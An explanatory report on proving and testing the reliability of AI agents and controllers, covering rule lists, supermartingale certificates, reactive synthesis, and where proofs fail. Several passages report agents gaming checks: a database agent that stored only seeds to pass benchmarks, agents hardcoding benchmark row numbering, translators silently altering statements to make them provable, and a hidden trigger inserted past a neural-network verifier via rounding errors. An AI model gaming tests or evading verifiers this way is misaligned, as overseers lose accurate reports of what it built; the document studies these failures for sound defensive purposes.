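When a list fails, the system tells the language model where and why. One early list had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal. The feedback identified a cell from which 19.3% of runs failed, the rule that applied there, and the move it allowed, which had a 0.15 probability of slipping into the obstacle. In its next answer, the language model added "not risky" to that rule, which ruled out such moves on every map where the rule applied.

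The rule lists were developed on maps of at most 11 by 11 cells and tested on maps of up to 20 by 20. Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of randomly generated maps and 89% of maps with a common layout, such as rooms joined by doors. Policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) passed on 77% and 60%. Decision trees did worse than reinforcement learning on the random maps and about as well on the common layouts. For every test map, at least one controller passed, so the language model's failures on the remaining 10% or so were due to weak rule lists, not impossible tasks. Its first attempts, without feedback or repair, passed on only 76% and 43%.

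Checking a stored list on a new map took a median of 2.7 seconds. Synthesising a new policy with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. But generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds, so the approach saves time only if the agent reuses its lists. On maps with a common layout, the time saved made up for the time spent generating a list after about nine maps of 10 by 10 cells, or three of 14 by 14.

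These guarantees apply to each requirement separately. The agent is allowed to hit the obstacle with probability up to 0.3 on each of three legs, and to enter the second goal too early with probability up to 0.2. These limits add up to more than 1, so they alone don't guarantee that any share of runs avoids all these faults. To bound that share, one would combine the requirements into a single formula and check it. The guarantees also assume that the model of each map is exact, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge. They add that rounding errors could invalidate PRISM's bounds, so they passed the closest cases to a second checker, which can use exact fractions.

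### Certificates for continuous worlds

A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so no program can list all its states. One can instead look for a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the probability of success is high enough, without computing that probability. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale for tasks of the form "reach the target region without entering the unsafe region". A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

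The certificate $V$ assigns a number to each state. One can think of it as a measure of danger. For a bound of $1 - 1/\lambda$ on the probability of success, with $\lambda > 1$, it must meet four conditions:

1. $V(x) \geq 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x) \leq 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(x) \geq \lambda$ in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, in every state outside the target with $V(x) \leq \lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$.

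We can see why these conditions suffice by stopping each run when it reaches the target or when $V$ reaches $\lambda$, whichever comes first. The average of $V$ starts at no more than 1, falls by at least $\varepsilon$ for each step taken, and cannot go below 0. The average number of steps is therefore at most $1/\varepsilon$, so a run eventually stops with probability 1. Let $q$ be the probability that a run stops because $V$ reached $\lambda$. Those runs contribute at least $q\lambda$ to the final average of $V$, which is at most 1, so $q \leq 1/\lambda$. All other runs reach the target, and they avoid the unsafe region because $V$ is at least $\lambda$ there.

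The argument covers both safety and liveness. The high values of $V$ in the unsafe region limit the risk that the agent enters it, and the steady decrease in $V$ rules out the agent wandering forever.

Consider a walker who stands five steps from a cliff and five steps from a goal in the opposite direction. Each step leads towards the goal with probability 0.7 and towards the cliff with probability 0.3. Let $x$ be the distance from the cliff in steps, and let $V(x) = 2^{5-x}$. A step towards the goal halves $V$ and a step towards the cliff doubles it, so the expected value after one step is

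$$0.7 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}V + 0.3 \cdot 2V = 0.95\,V.$$

$V$ falls by 5% in expectation at each step. It equals 1 at the start and 32 at the cliff, so the walker reaches the goal with probability at least $31/32$, or about 96.9%. $V$ is at least $1/16$ until the walker reaches the goal, which means each step lowers it by at least $1/320$ on average, so the walk takes at most 320 steps on average.

This example is small enough to solve exactly. The walker reaches the goal with probability $1/(1 + (3/7)^5)$, about 98.6%, after about 12 steps on average. Both certified figures are correct but loose, especially the number of steps. Replacing the base 2 with a larger one tightens the probability bound. Any base between 1 and $7/3$ works, and bases just below $7/3$ certify nearly 98.6%. At $7/3$ itself, the expected decrease is zero, so the function no longer proves that the walker ever arrives.

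A loose certificate can remain valid when the model is slightly wrong, though. $V = 2^{5-x}$ decreases in expectation whenever the probability of a step towards the goal is above $2/3$, so the 96.9% bound holds even if that probability isn't exactly 0.7. At 0.65 the certificate fails, and the true probability of success is about 95.7%, below the bound.

### Finding certificates for neural networks

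For the walker, one can guess $V$ and check it by hand. For a neural network that controls a moving machine, Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as $V$. A program called the learner adjusts both networks until the four conditions seem to hold. A second program, the verifier, then tries to prove that they do. If it finds a state that breaks a condition, it returns that state to the learner as a counterexample, and the cycle repeats. If time runs out, the procedure returns "unknown".

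The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it lays a grid over them. At each grid point $\tilde{x}$ it checks a stricter form of the fourth condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state})\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $K$ bounds how fast the expected decrease can change with the state. The bound $K$ comes from the Lipschitz constants of both networks and of the world model. (A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of distance.) The expected decrease at any state differs from that at the nearest grid point by at most $\tau K$, so a margin of that size at the grid points covers all the states in between.

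With a limit of three hours per task, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. Žikelić and colleagues also tried policies with very little training on the same three tasks. The verifier could not certify any of them as they stood. When the learner could also change the policies, the method still failed on the pendulum but certified the other two, with bounds of 96.7% and 80.9% that apply only to the revised policies.

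High probabilities are hard to certify because they require a very fine grid. To certify 99.9999%, $V$ must rise from at most 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe region, so it must be very steep somewhere in between. This makes $K$ large, so the verifier needs a smaller $\tau$ and many more grid points. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, addressed this by training the network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also computed tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants. With both changes, they certified 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in under three minutes on average. Without these changes, their implementation of the earlier method never certified more than 99.9%, and on one task it could not certify even 80%.

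The methods so far treat time as a series of steps, but a real machine moves continuously. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) point out in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that a step-by-step model only approximates this motion, so a proof for the model gives no formal guarantee for the continuous system. Their certificate uses the expected rate of change at each instant instead of the expected change per step. It also covers tasks where the agent must reach a target region and stay there, such as keeping a pendulum upright, and gives one bound for reaching the region safely and another for staying in it.

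### Controllers that rely on promises

Trustworthy probabilities aren't always available. A hospital may not know how likely a nurse is to leave a door open, but it can require staff to open any locked door eventually. Reactive synthesis uses such promises instead of probabilities, and it builds a controller rather than checking an existing one.

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, start from a formula of the form

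$$\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s,$$

where $\varphi_e$ lists the promises about the surroundings and $\varphi_s$ is the robot's task. Each side can fix the initial situation, restrict what may happen from one step to the next, and name conditions that must recur forever. A recurring condition has the form $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,b$, meaning that at every point, $b$ will hold again later.

The synthesis program treats the problem as a game. In each round, the surroundings determine what the robot's sensors detect, and the robot then chooses its move. The program works backwards from the goal. It finds the situations from which the robot can reach the goal in one round whatever the sensors show, then those from which it can force its way into the first group, and so on. It also uses the promises, since the surroundings may delay a promised event but not forever. If the robot can force its way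 to the goal from the starting situation, the moves recorded during the search form the controller. Otherwise the program produces no controller, which means that something is wrong with the task or the promises.

Suppose the hospital robot must keep returning to the ward forever, and can only get there by a lift that may be full. If the lift can stay full forever, no controller can guarantee this. If we assume $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{free}$, meaning that the lift is free infinitely often, a simple controller can wait at the door and get in as soon as the lift is free. This works because the robot senses the lift and then moves before the situation changes. If its moves took effect one round later, the lift could fill up each time just before the robot got in, and the assumption would no longer be enough.

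The resulting guarantee is that the robot succeeds in every run in which its surroundings behave as assumed, not in some percentage of them. If the surroundings violate an assumption, the formula is true whatever the robot does, so nothing is guaranteed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues state this limit, along with their assumptions that the sensors are never wrong and that the robot has a complete map. The delivery robot from the first section would get no controller under these rules, because any attempt may ruin the parcel. Its designers would have to assume that parcels never break, and the guarantee would then not cover runs in which one does.

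A robot can also satisfy $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s$ by making $\varphi_e$, the assumption about its surroundings, false. For example, a robot that parks in the lift doorway, so that the lift is never free again, satisfies the formula without ever reaching the ward. Designers therefore need to choose assumptions that the robot cannot make false.

The restricted form of the formulas keeps the computation manageable. For full linear temporal logic, the time needed is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) notes. This is growth like $2^{2^n}$, which already has more than 300 digits when $n = 10$. The restricted form, called GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1), cannot express every requirement. For example, it cannot express "From some point on, the door stays shut forever". But Kress-Gazit and colleagues found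 that most of the robot tasks they encountered could be expressed in GR(1) or translated into it.

### Combining the bounds of sub-tasks

A long task may be too hard to certify in one piece. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) divide such a task into a graph. Each node is a region of states, such as the middle of a room, and each edge is the sub-task of getting from one region to the next without entering an unsafe region. The method trains a separate policy and certificate for each edge and looks for the highest probability of success it can certify. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives a lower bound on the probability of completing the whole path, and the method chooses the path with the highest bound.

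The method was tested on a floor plan of nine rooms in a three-by-three square, where random noise disturbs each step and the agent must not touch the walls. The earlier method, using a single policy for the whole journey, could not certify any probability of success. The combined method found a route in three parts with certified probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give 33.0% for the whole task. The simplest-looking route, through the bottom right room, could not be certified because the verifier failed on part of it.

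The bounds can be multiplied because each one holds from every state in the region where its sub-task starts, so it applies wherever in that region the previous policy leaves the agent. Measured success rates don't have this property. Suppose a robot gets through doors in 90% of tests and crosses rooms in 90% of tests. If it usually comes through doors at an angle, and crosses rooms badly after doing so, it may complete the two in sequence much less than 81% of the time, because the room-crossing tests mostly used starting positions that are rare in practice.

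The product shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. Twenty sub-tasks certified at 99% each give a bound of only 82%, and a bound of 99% for the whole task requires about 99.95% for each part. Žikelić and colleagues therefore also derived a tighter bound from the same kind of certificate. If $V$ falls in expectation to at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its value at each step, and the agent needs at least $N$ steps to reach the unsafe region, then success has probability at least

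$$1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\gamma^{N}.$$

For the walker, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\lambda = 32$ and $N = 5$, so the certified probability rises from 96.9% to 97.6%. The gain is larger when $\lambda$ is larger. With the values used for the nine rooms, the certified probability rises from 99% to 99.87% for a certificate that reaches 100 in the unsafe region.

The proof guarantees a success rate of at least 33.0% if the model is right, but the real rate may be far higher. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the combined policies, the agent never touched a wall. An operator would learn more from such runs about how often the robot will succeed, provided the simulation is realistic.

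The graphs can express sequences of sub-tasks and choices between them. They cannot express every task that linear temporal logic can, such as a patrol that must continue forever. Other researchers have extended certificates toward such tasks. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) deals with ω-regular specifications, which include every formula of linear temporal logic.

### How large a world can be

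Splitting up a task shortens each proof, but every sub-task still has as many variables as the original world. The number of variables is the main obstacle for certificates, because the grid that covers them grows exponentially with each added variable. Badings and colleagues certified tasks with three variables within about ten minutes. With four variables, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

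Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, went further by building the proof into the training. They divide the space of states into cells and compute the worst possible violation of the conditions in each cell. They then train the network to bring the total down to zero, at which point the certificate is valid everywhere. The program splits cells where the conditions still fail and merges cells where they hold comfortably. To measure how the cost grows, they certified a 95% success probability for a standard random process with two to five variables:

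| Variables | Cells | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, by Neustroev and colleagues, ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues reached ten variables only by checking random samples of states, which leaves a small part of the state space without a guarantee.

Their most realistic example is NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off vertically and then fly forwards. They modelled it with three variables, whereas a full description of a rigid aircraft's motion needs twelve, for its position, orientation, velocity and rotation. In this model, they trained a controller for the change from near-hovering to forward flight and proved that it succeeds with probability at least 95%, which took about 23 hours. In simulation, the controller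 succeeded every time.

The controllers are also small. Badings and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Neustroev and colleagues observe that control networks are typically much smaller than those that process images or language.

In finite worlds, proof is limited by the number of states that fit in memory, and a restrictive policy can reduce that number. Arya and colleagues also tested their rule lists on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which two ghosts move at random. For a game of length 100, PRISM could not build the model with all possible moves. After a rule list excluded most of the moves, 14.1 million states remained, and PRISM could check them. The ghosts caught Pac-Man more often than the requirement allowed, and no rule list met the requirement on any game longer than 20.

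## Which assumptions behind such proofs have failed in practice?

Engineers have recorded failures in all four parts of such a proof: the specification, the world model, the description of the agent and the checker. Language models are making proofs much easier to write, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and world model, because a checker can't verify that either is right.

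### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

People usually describe a task in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate it into a formal language before a program can prove anything about it. Language models can do this quickly and usually get the grammar right, but they are less reliable about the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent verification, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. If the hospital's goal is translated as "the parcel has left the storeroom", a planning program can find a provably correct plan that leaves the parcel in the lift.

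In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, built on GPT-5.2, that translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent could search Lean's library and revise its work when Lean reported an error. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, to separate the agent's errors from the judges'. They found 54 real errors and 13 mistakes by the judges, so nearly a quarter of the 227 translations were well formed but had the wrong meaning.

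Lean's error messages contributed to the problem because an agent can often clear an error by changing what the statement claims. The messages accounted for most of the rise in well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the judges' test of meaning.

Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge and no tools, 21% of GPT-5.2's own translations passed, compared with 83% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found errors in only four.

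These tests mostly use true statements, but a system that checks an agent's reasoning is useful mainly when the reasoning is wrong. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) built *FaithformBench* to test that case. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model make each one wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a proving program tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation of a wrong step is false, so it can't be proved. If the program proves the translation of a wrong step, the translator must have changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

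One of the correct steps was that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 45$. This is true because $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x$. The altered step had 51 instead of 45. Kimina, a model trained specifically for translation into Lean, turned it into

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{N}:\quad 3^x = 5 \;\Rightarrow\; 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The error is in the symbol $\mathbb{N}$, which restricts $x$ to the natural numbers. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so the premise is never true, and the statement is logically true whatever its conclusion. One could prove $3^{x+2} = 52$ in the same way. If $x$ may be any real number, the premise holds for $x \approx 1.465$, and the conclusion is false. Kimina did use real numbers when it translated the correct version of the step.

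All four specialised translators made silent corrections at high rates, and those best at translating correct steps made the most. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training these models to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made significantly fewer. The method finds only changes that turn a false statement into a true one or the reverse, so the real number of unfaithful translations may be higher.

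The same thing happens with errors that people make on their own. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tutoring system that translates students' proofs. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, and the system corrected the mistake in translation when it was supposed to find it.

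Some of these faults are easy to look for. A program can search for a case that satisfies the premises, and if there is none, the specification guarantees nothing. Testing the specification on examples can show whether it accepts a good delivery and rejects a parcel left in the lift. Asking another language model to review the specification is less dependable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs, some rejected correct ones, and some left out assumptions about the input. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

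### The database that stopped storing data

Tests can also fail to check for what people want. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses agents to write software and then improve it over many rounds. One of its projects was a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed the correctness checks.

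A reviewer surprised by the speed read the code and found a random number generator in the part that should have looked up values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a short seed by a fixed rule, and the agent used that rule in its store. The store kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. It was fast because the whole workload now fitted in memory, but it could not have returned data that the rule had not generated, such as a customer's photograph.

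*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) traces the failure to written requirements that left out the need for the store to keep whatever values users supply, and to benchmark values that were predictable in a way that real data are not. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls these problems the requirement gap and the model gap. Both are much older than language models, but agents find more of these gaps because they search for ways to raise a score far faster than people do.

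A proof would have caught this shortcut if the specification had required that, for every key and every value, reading the key returns the value last written under it. Sixteen bytes can distinguish only $2^{128}$ values, so a store that keeps nothing else can't return every possible longer value. To cover whether the data survive a power cut, the specification would need a separate requirement.

*GenDB-V* (2026) applies this remedy to a whole database engine. Its formal targets are fixed and include a requirement that storage lose no information. Agents write the code and the proofs, and Verus checks them. The resulting verified engine reportedly ran a standard benchmark 22 to 61 times faster than the databases Umbra and DuckDB.

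Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) shows that this speed-up can't come from ordinary query processing. Umbra needs about 540 milliseconds for the benchmark's 22 queries at one standard size, so a system 22 times faster would take about 25 milliseconds, but reading the data from memory alone takes about 280. The agents had written the engine to build data structures for individual queries while loading the data, so most of the work was done before the queries ran. Without these structures, the engine was still about three times faster, but the agents had written the benchmark's numbering scheme into the code. For example, the code reads customer $k$ from row $k-1$.

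The code checks whether its assumptions about the data hold, so the shortcut need not produce wrong answers. But its speed depends on the data following the benchmark's pattern, and no theorem covered speed. Once the agents could no longer gain by losing data, they took the shortcut on speed, the one quantity measured only by a benchmark.

Hidden tests help with such quantities. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), agents designed a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on a common record. The agents took fewer shortcuts after the researchers added a separate set of tests and told them it existed, but not what it contained. The researchers still had to remove one trick by hand, in which an agent had sent each request twice, over two connections to the same server, and used whichever copy arrived first.

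### A certificate after the surroundings change

A world model that was accurate when engineers wrote it can be wrong a week later. In the earlier example, a walker stands five steps from a cliff and five steps from a goal. The certificate $V(x) = 2^{5-x}$, where $x$ is the distance from the cliff, proved that the walker reaches the goal with probability at least 96.9%. If ice then covers the two positions nearest the cliff, and nobody knows how the walker will move on it, the certificate is no longer valid, because the proof required $V$ to fall in expectation at those positions too.

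In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show how to recover part of the guarantee without building a new certificate. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $V$ in the changed region, and stop the walk as soon as $V$ reaches $m$. Until then, the walker has been only on unchanged ground, where $V$ still falls in expectation. The original argument therefore still works with $m$ as the danger level, and the probability that $V$ ever gets that high is at most $1/m$. If the old guarantee was $\rho$, the new one is

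$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The icy positions have $V$ values of 8 and 16, so $m = 8$ and the walker still reaches the goal with probability at least 87.5%, even if the first step onto the ice always ends in a fall. The exact probability of reaching the goal without touching the ice is about 92.2%, so the recovered bound is correct but loose, like the original one.

If the ice lies between the walker and the goal, $V$ is below 1 there and the method recovers nothing, which is reasonable because the walker has to cross it. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a better bound if nothing is known about the changed region.

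They tested the method on the nine-room floor plan that Žikelić and colleagues had used. A robot had a certified probability of 88% of getting from the middle room to the room next to it. Water then spilled in a corner room that the robot didn't need to enter. The guarantee fell to 70% because the certificate didn't put a tight enough limit on the chance that the robot would drift into the corner. The planned route across the whole building passed through that corner, so its guarantee fell to zero. The program then recalculated the bound for each pair of neighbouring rooms and found a different route with a guarantee of about 34%.

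Recovering the bound took about a thousandth of the time needed to train and verify new certificates. Adjusting the old certificates took longer than recovery but less time than training new ones. Across seven possible locations of the change, the average guarantee for the whole journey was 38% with recovery, 42% with adjustment and 20% with new certificates. Recovery did worst when the change was next to the destination, where it gave 24% and adjustment gave 40%.

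The method requires engineers to identify every place where conditions have changed. That is realistic for local changes, such as a wet floor or a blocked corridor. But if the hospital starts to use heavier parcels, the robot will move differently in every room, so engineers cannot rely on the old certificate for any of them.

### The agent that was proved and the agent that runs

A proof relies on a mathematical description of the agent's program, which can differ from the code. *SysMoBench*, by Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), measures how well language models write such descriptions. The models receive the source code of eleven real systems, such as operating-system locks and programs that keep a group of servers in agreement, and must describe each in TLA⁺, a specification language.

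The benchmark then compares the descriptions with recordings of the real programs. The current version takes many short pieces from each recording, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and a model checker tests whether the description allows that change. In newer results that the benchmark's developers published in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the latest leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the real program.

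Often the model had described a textbook version of the system. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, elects a leader by vote, and its code keeps only the latest vote from each server. Claude Sonnet's description kept the old votes too, so a server that switched from candidate A to candidate B would count towards a majority for both. It also left out situations that arise in every election round, such as a message arriving from a later round. The real server updates its own round number and then reads the message, but the server in the description could not act on it.

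Leaving out states that the real program enters is the more dangerous error, because the proof may succeed without covering what happens in those states. If the description instead allows states the program never enters, the check may fail on a true property, and somebody will investigate.

In the 2025 results, the descriptions violated 41.9% of the liveness properties they were supposed to satisfy, but only 8.3% of the safety properties. A common cause was a missing or wrong fairness assumption, like the hospital's promise that the lift will keep becoming free.

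Agents that can read the whole code base and run the tools do better than a single request to a language model. Specula, an agent the same team built for this purpose, gets full marks for conformance on the current tasks. But those marks are based on recorded runs, so they don't cover code that never ran during the recordings. The recordings contained no examples of one lock operation.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a mechanical translator for proofs about code, ideally one that has itself been proved correct. If engineers find a bug in one of its rules, they can fix every translation that uses the rule. An easier check is to run the program and its description on the same random inputs and compare the results, which finds some errors but does not prove there are none.

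Even a fully verified program has to communicate with unverified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, lost data or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools.

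Chapar's proof assumed that the network neither loses nor duplicates messages, but the running system used UDP, an internet protocol that can do both. Duplicated messages could make the stored data inconsistent, and lost ones could keep updates from ever taking effect. IronFleet had a bug in its specification. Its developers intended the system to carry out each client's request exactly once, but the specification did not ensure this.

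Neural networks add a problem with arithmetic. Most proofs about them treat every calculation as exact, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format,

$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

The 64-bit floating-point format can't represent $10^{16} + 1$ exactly, so the computer rounds it to $10^{16}$ and the 1 disappears. Because of this rounding, the result of a longer sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ from one processor to another.

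In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors to attack a verifier. They built a small network with very large weights that behaved differently under rounding than the verifier calculated. Adding it to an ordinary network let them insert a hidden trigger that changed the network's behaviour, while the verifier still certified the network as safe. Small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to be possible.

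Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that normally trained networks are vulnerable too. A verifier had certified that no small change to certain images could alter how a network classified them. Jia and Rinard looked for images close to the limit of what the verifier could certify, and found small changes that did alter the classification.

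Rounding errors are tiny, so unless someone has tampered with the network, they mostly matter when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. One solution is to round every bound in the unfavourable direction, which weakens the proof slightly but keeps it sound. The proof must also allow for rounding when the network runs, whatever order the processor may add the numbers in. An operator who receives a network from an untrusted supplier has more reason to insist on these precautions than one who trained the network.

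### Errors in the checker

How much code users must trust depends on the kind of checker. Proof assistants such as Lean have a small kernel that checks every step of a finished proof. Users don't have to trust the program that found the proof, which may be enormous and full of errors, because the kernel should reject a wrong proof. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is only about 400 lines of code, which one person can read in an afternoon.

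The kernels that check proofs do have bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues reported that developers had found on average one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq. One bug confused cases in data types that had more than 256 of them, which a user could exploit to prove a false statement. An honest user is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident and end up with the false theorem they hoped to prove. A language model trained with rewards for accepted proofs may be more likely to exploit one, because training could reinforce any trick that gets a proof accepted.

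Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for the core of Coq's logic and used Coq to prove it correct. They had to assume one property of the logic that implies its consistency, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Users can also run a finished proof through a second, independently written kernel, which would catch any error the two kernels don't share.

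Most model checkers and neural network verifiers don't produce a proof that a small kernel could check. Their users have to trust the whole program, including its numerical libraries, although they can compare its results with another tool's.

The assumption that the software surrounding the proving program works correctly has also failed. Fonseca and colleagues found two bugs in verification tools, one of which caused IronFleet's tool to report success when the proving program had crashed. The logic was sound, but another program had misread the proving program's output. A developer could have shipped unverified code that had been reported as verified.

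*AIProver* (2026) is a system that translates mathematical research into Lean. Even if Lean's kernel had no bugs, the system would need a separate judge to check each formal theorem against the original. One kernel bug a year is a minor risk compared with the error rates for translation.

### The failures that proof eliminated

The best evidence that proof works comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and turned some into code that silently gave wrong results.

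One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The random programs exposed errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Some came from the stage that reads the source code. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced a number that was too large and the next program in the chain rejected it.

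Researchers testing compilers found no bugs in the stages of CompCert that improve a program's speed, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs in those stages. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler they had tested for which they couldn't find any wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent trying.

Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems. None of the 16 bugs they found was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such protocols are hard to get right and unverified systems have bugs in them. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. After years of expert work on the specification, its developers proved that the code meets it for every input.

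An unfinished proof can also be useful. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean and TLA⁺. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. The bugs were real whether or not Claude's descriptions were accurate, though the work did not prove the kit correct. Agents can also rewrite code more freely when a checker rejects every change that breaks the proof. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports this for a data compression program.

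Proof has removed whole classes of error from the parts it covers, including errors that extensive testing would probably have missed. The remaining errors tend to lie at the boundaries between what is proved and what is not, which makes them easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues wrote testing tools aimed only at those boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Similarly, the hospital could spend less time testing whether the delivery robot attempts the stages in the right order, which a proof can settle, and more time testing the tray sensor, the connection to the lift, and the estimate that one attempt in ten ruins the parcel.

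## What can test runs show about an agent's reliability?

The number of test deliveries the hospital needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ on each run, and one run does not affect the next. It then completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. After a clean series, testers can reject any $q$ that would have made the series less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

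$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent succeeds in all $n$ independent test runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$, where the 3 is $\ln 20$ rounded up slightly. Showing that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The approximation is too rough for very short series, but the exact lower bound on the success rate, $0.05^{1/n}$, works for any length. Five successes out of five show only that the success rate is at least $0.05^{1/5}$, or about 55%. A hospital robot with a true success rate of 56% would complete all five deliveries in a demonstration about once in 18 tries.

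One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. Testers who see a single failure therefore need about 4,700 runs to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. They also have to count every run, because a team that restarts its count after each failure will eventually record a series of successes of any length, even with a poor agent.

These bounds are much tighter near 100% than Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of the hospital's sampling guarantee in the first section. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin whatever the observed success rate, so 3,000 clean runs would support a claim of only 97.8%.

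### Failures too rare for testing

An operator with enough computers can run a software agent 3,000 times in a day, but some failures have to be far rarer than one in a thousand. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the $3/n$ rule, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a catastrophe. Running continuously, one machine would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand machines would need 342 years.

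Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One idea is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job, so that the system fails only if both do. If each program fails once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could establish each program's failure rate with about 90,000 hours of testing without a failure. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. To confirm that two programs almost never fail together, testers would still have to run them together for billions of hours, which the idea was meant to avoid.

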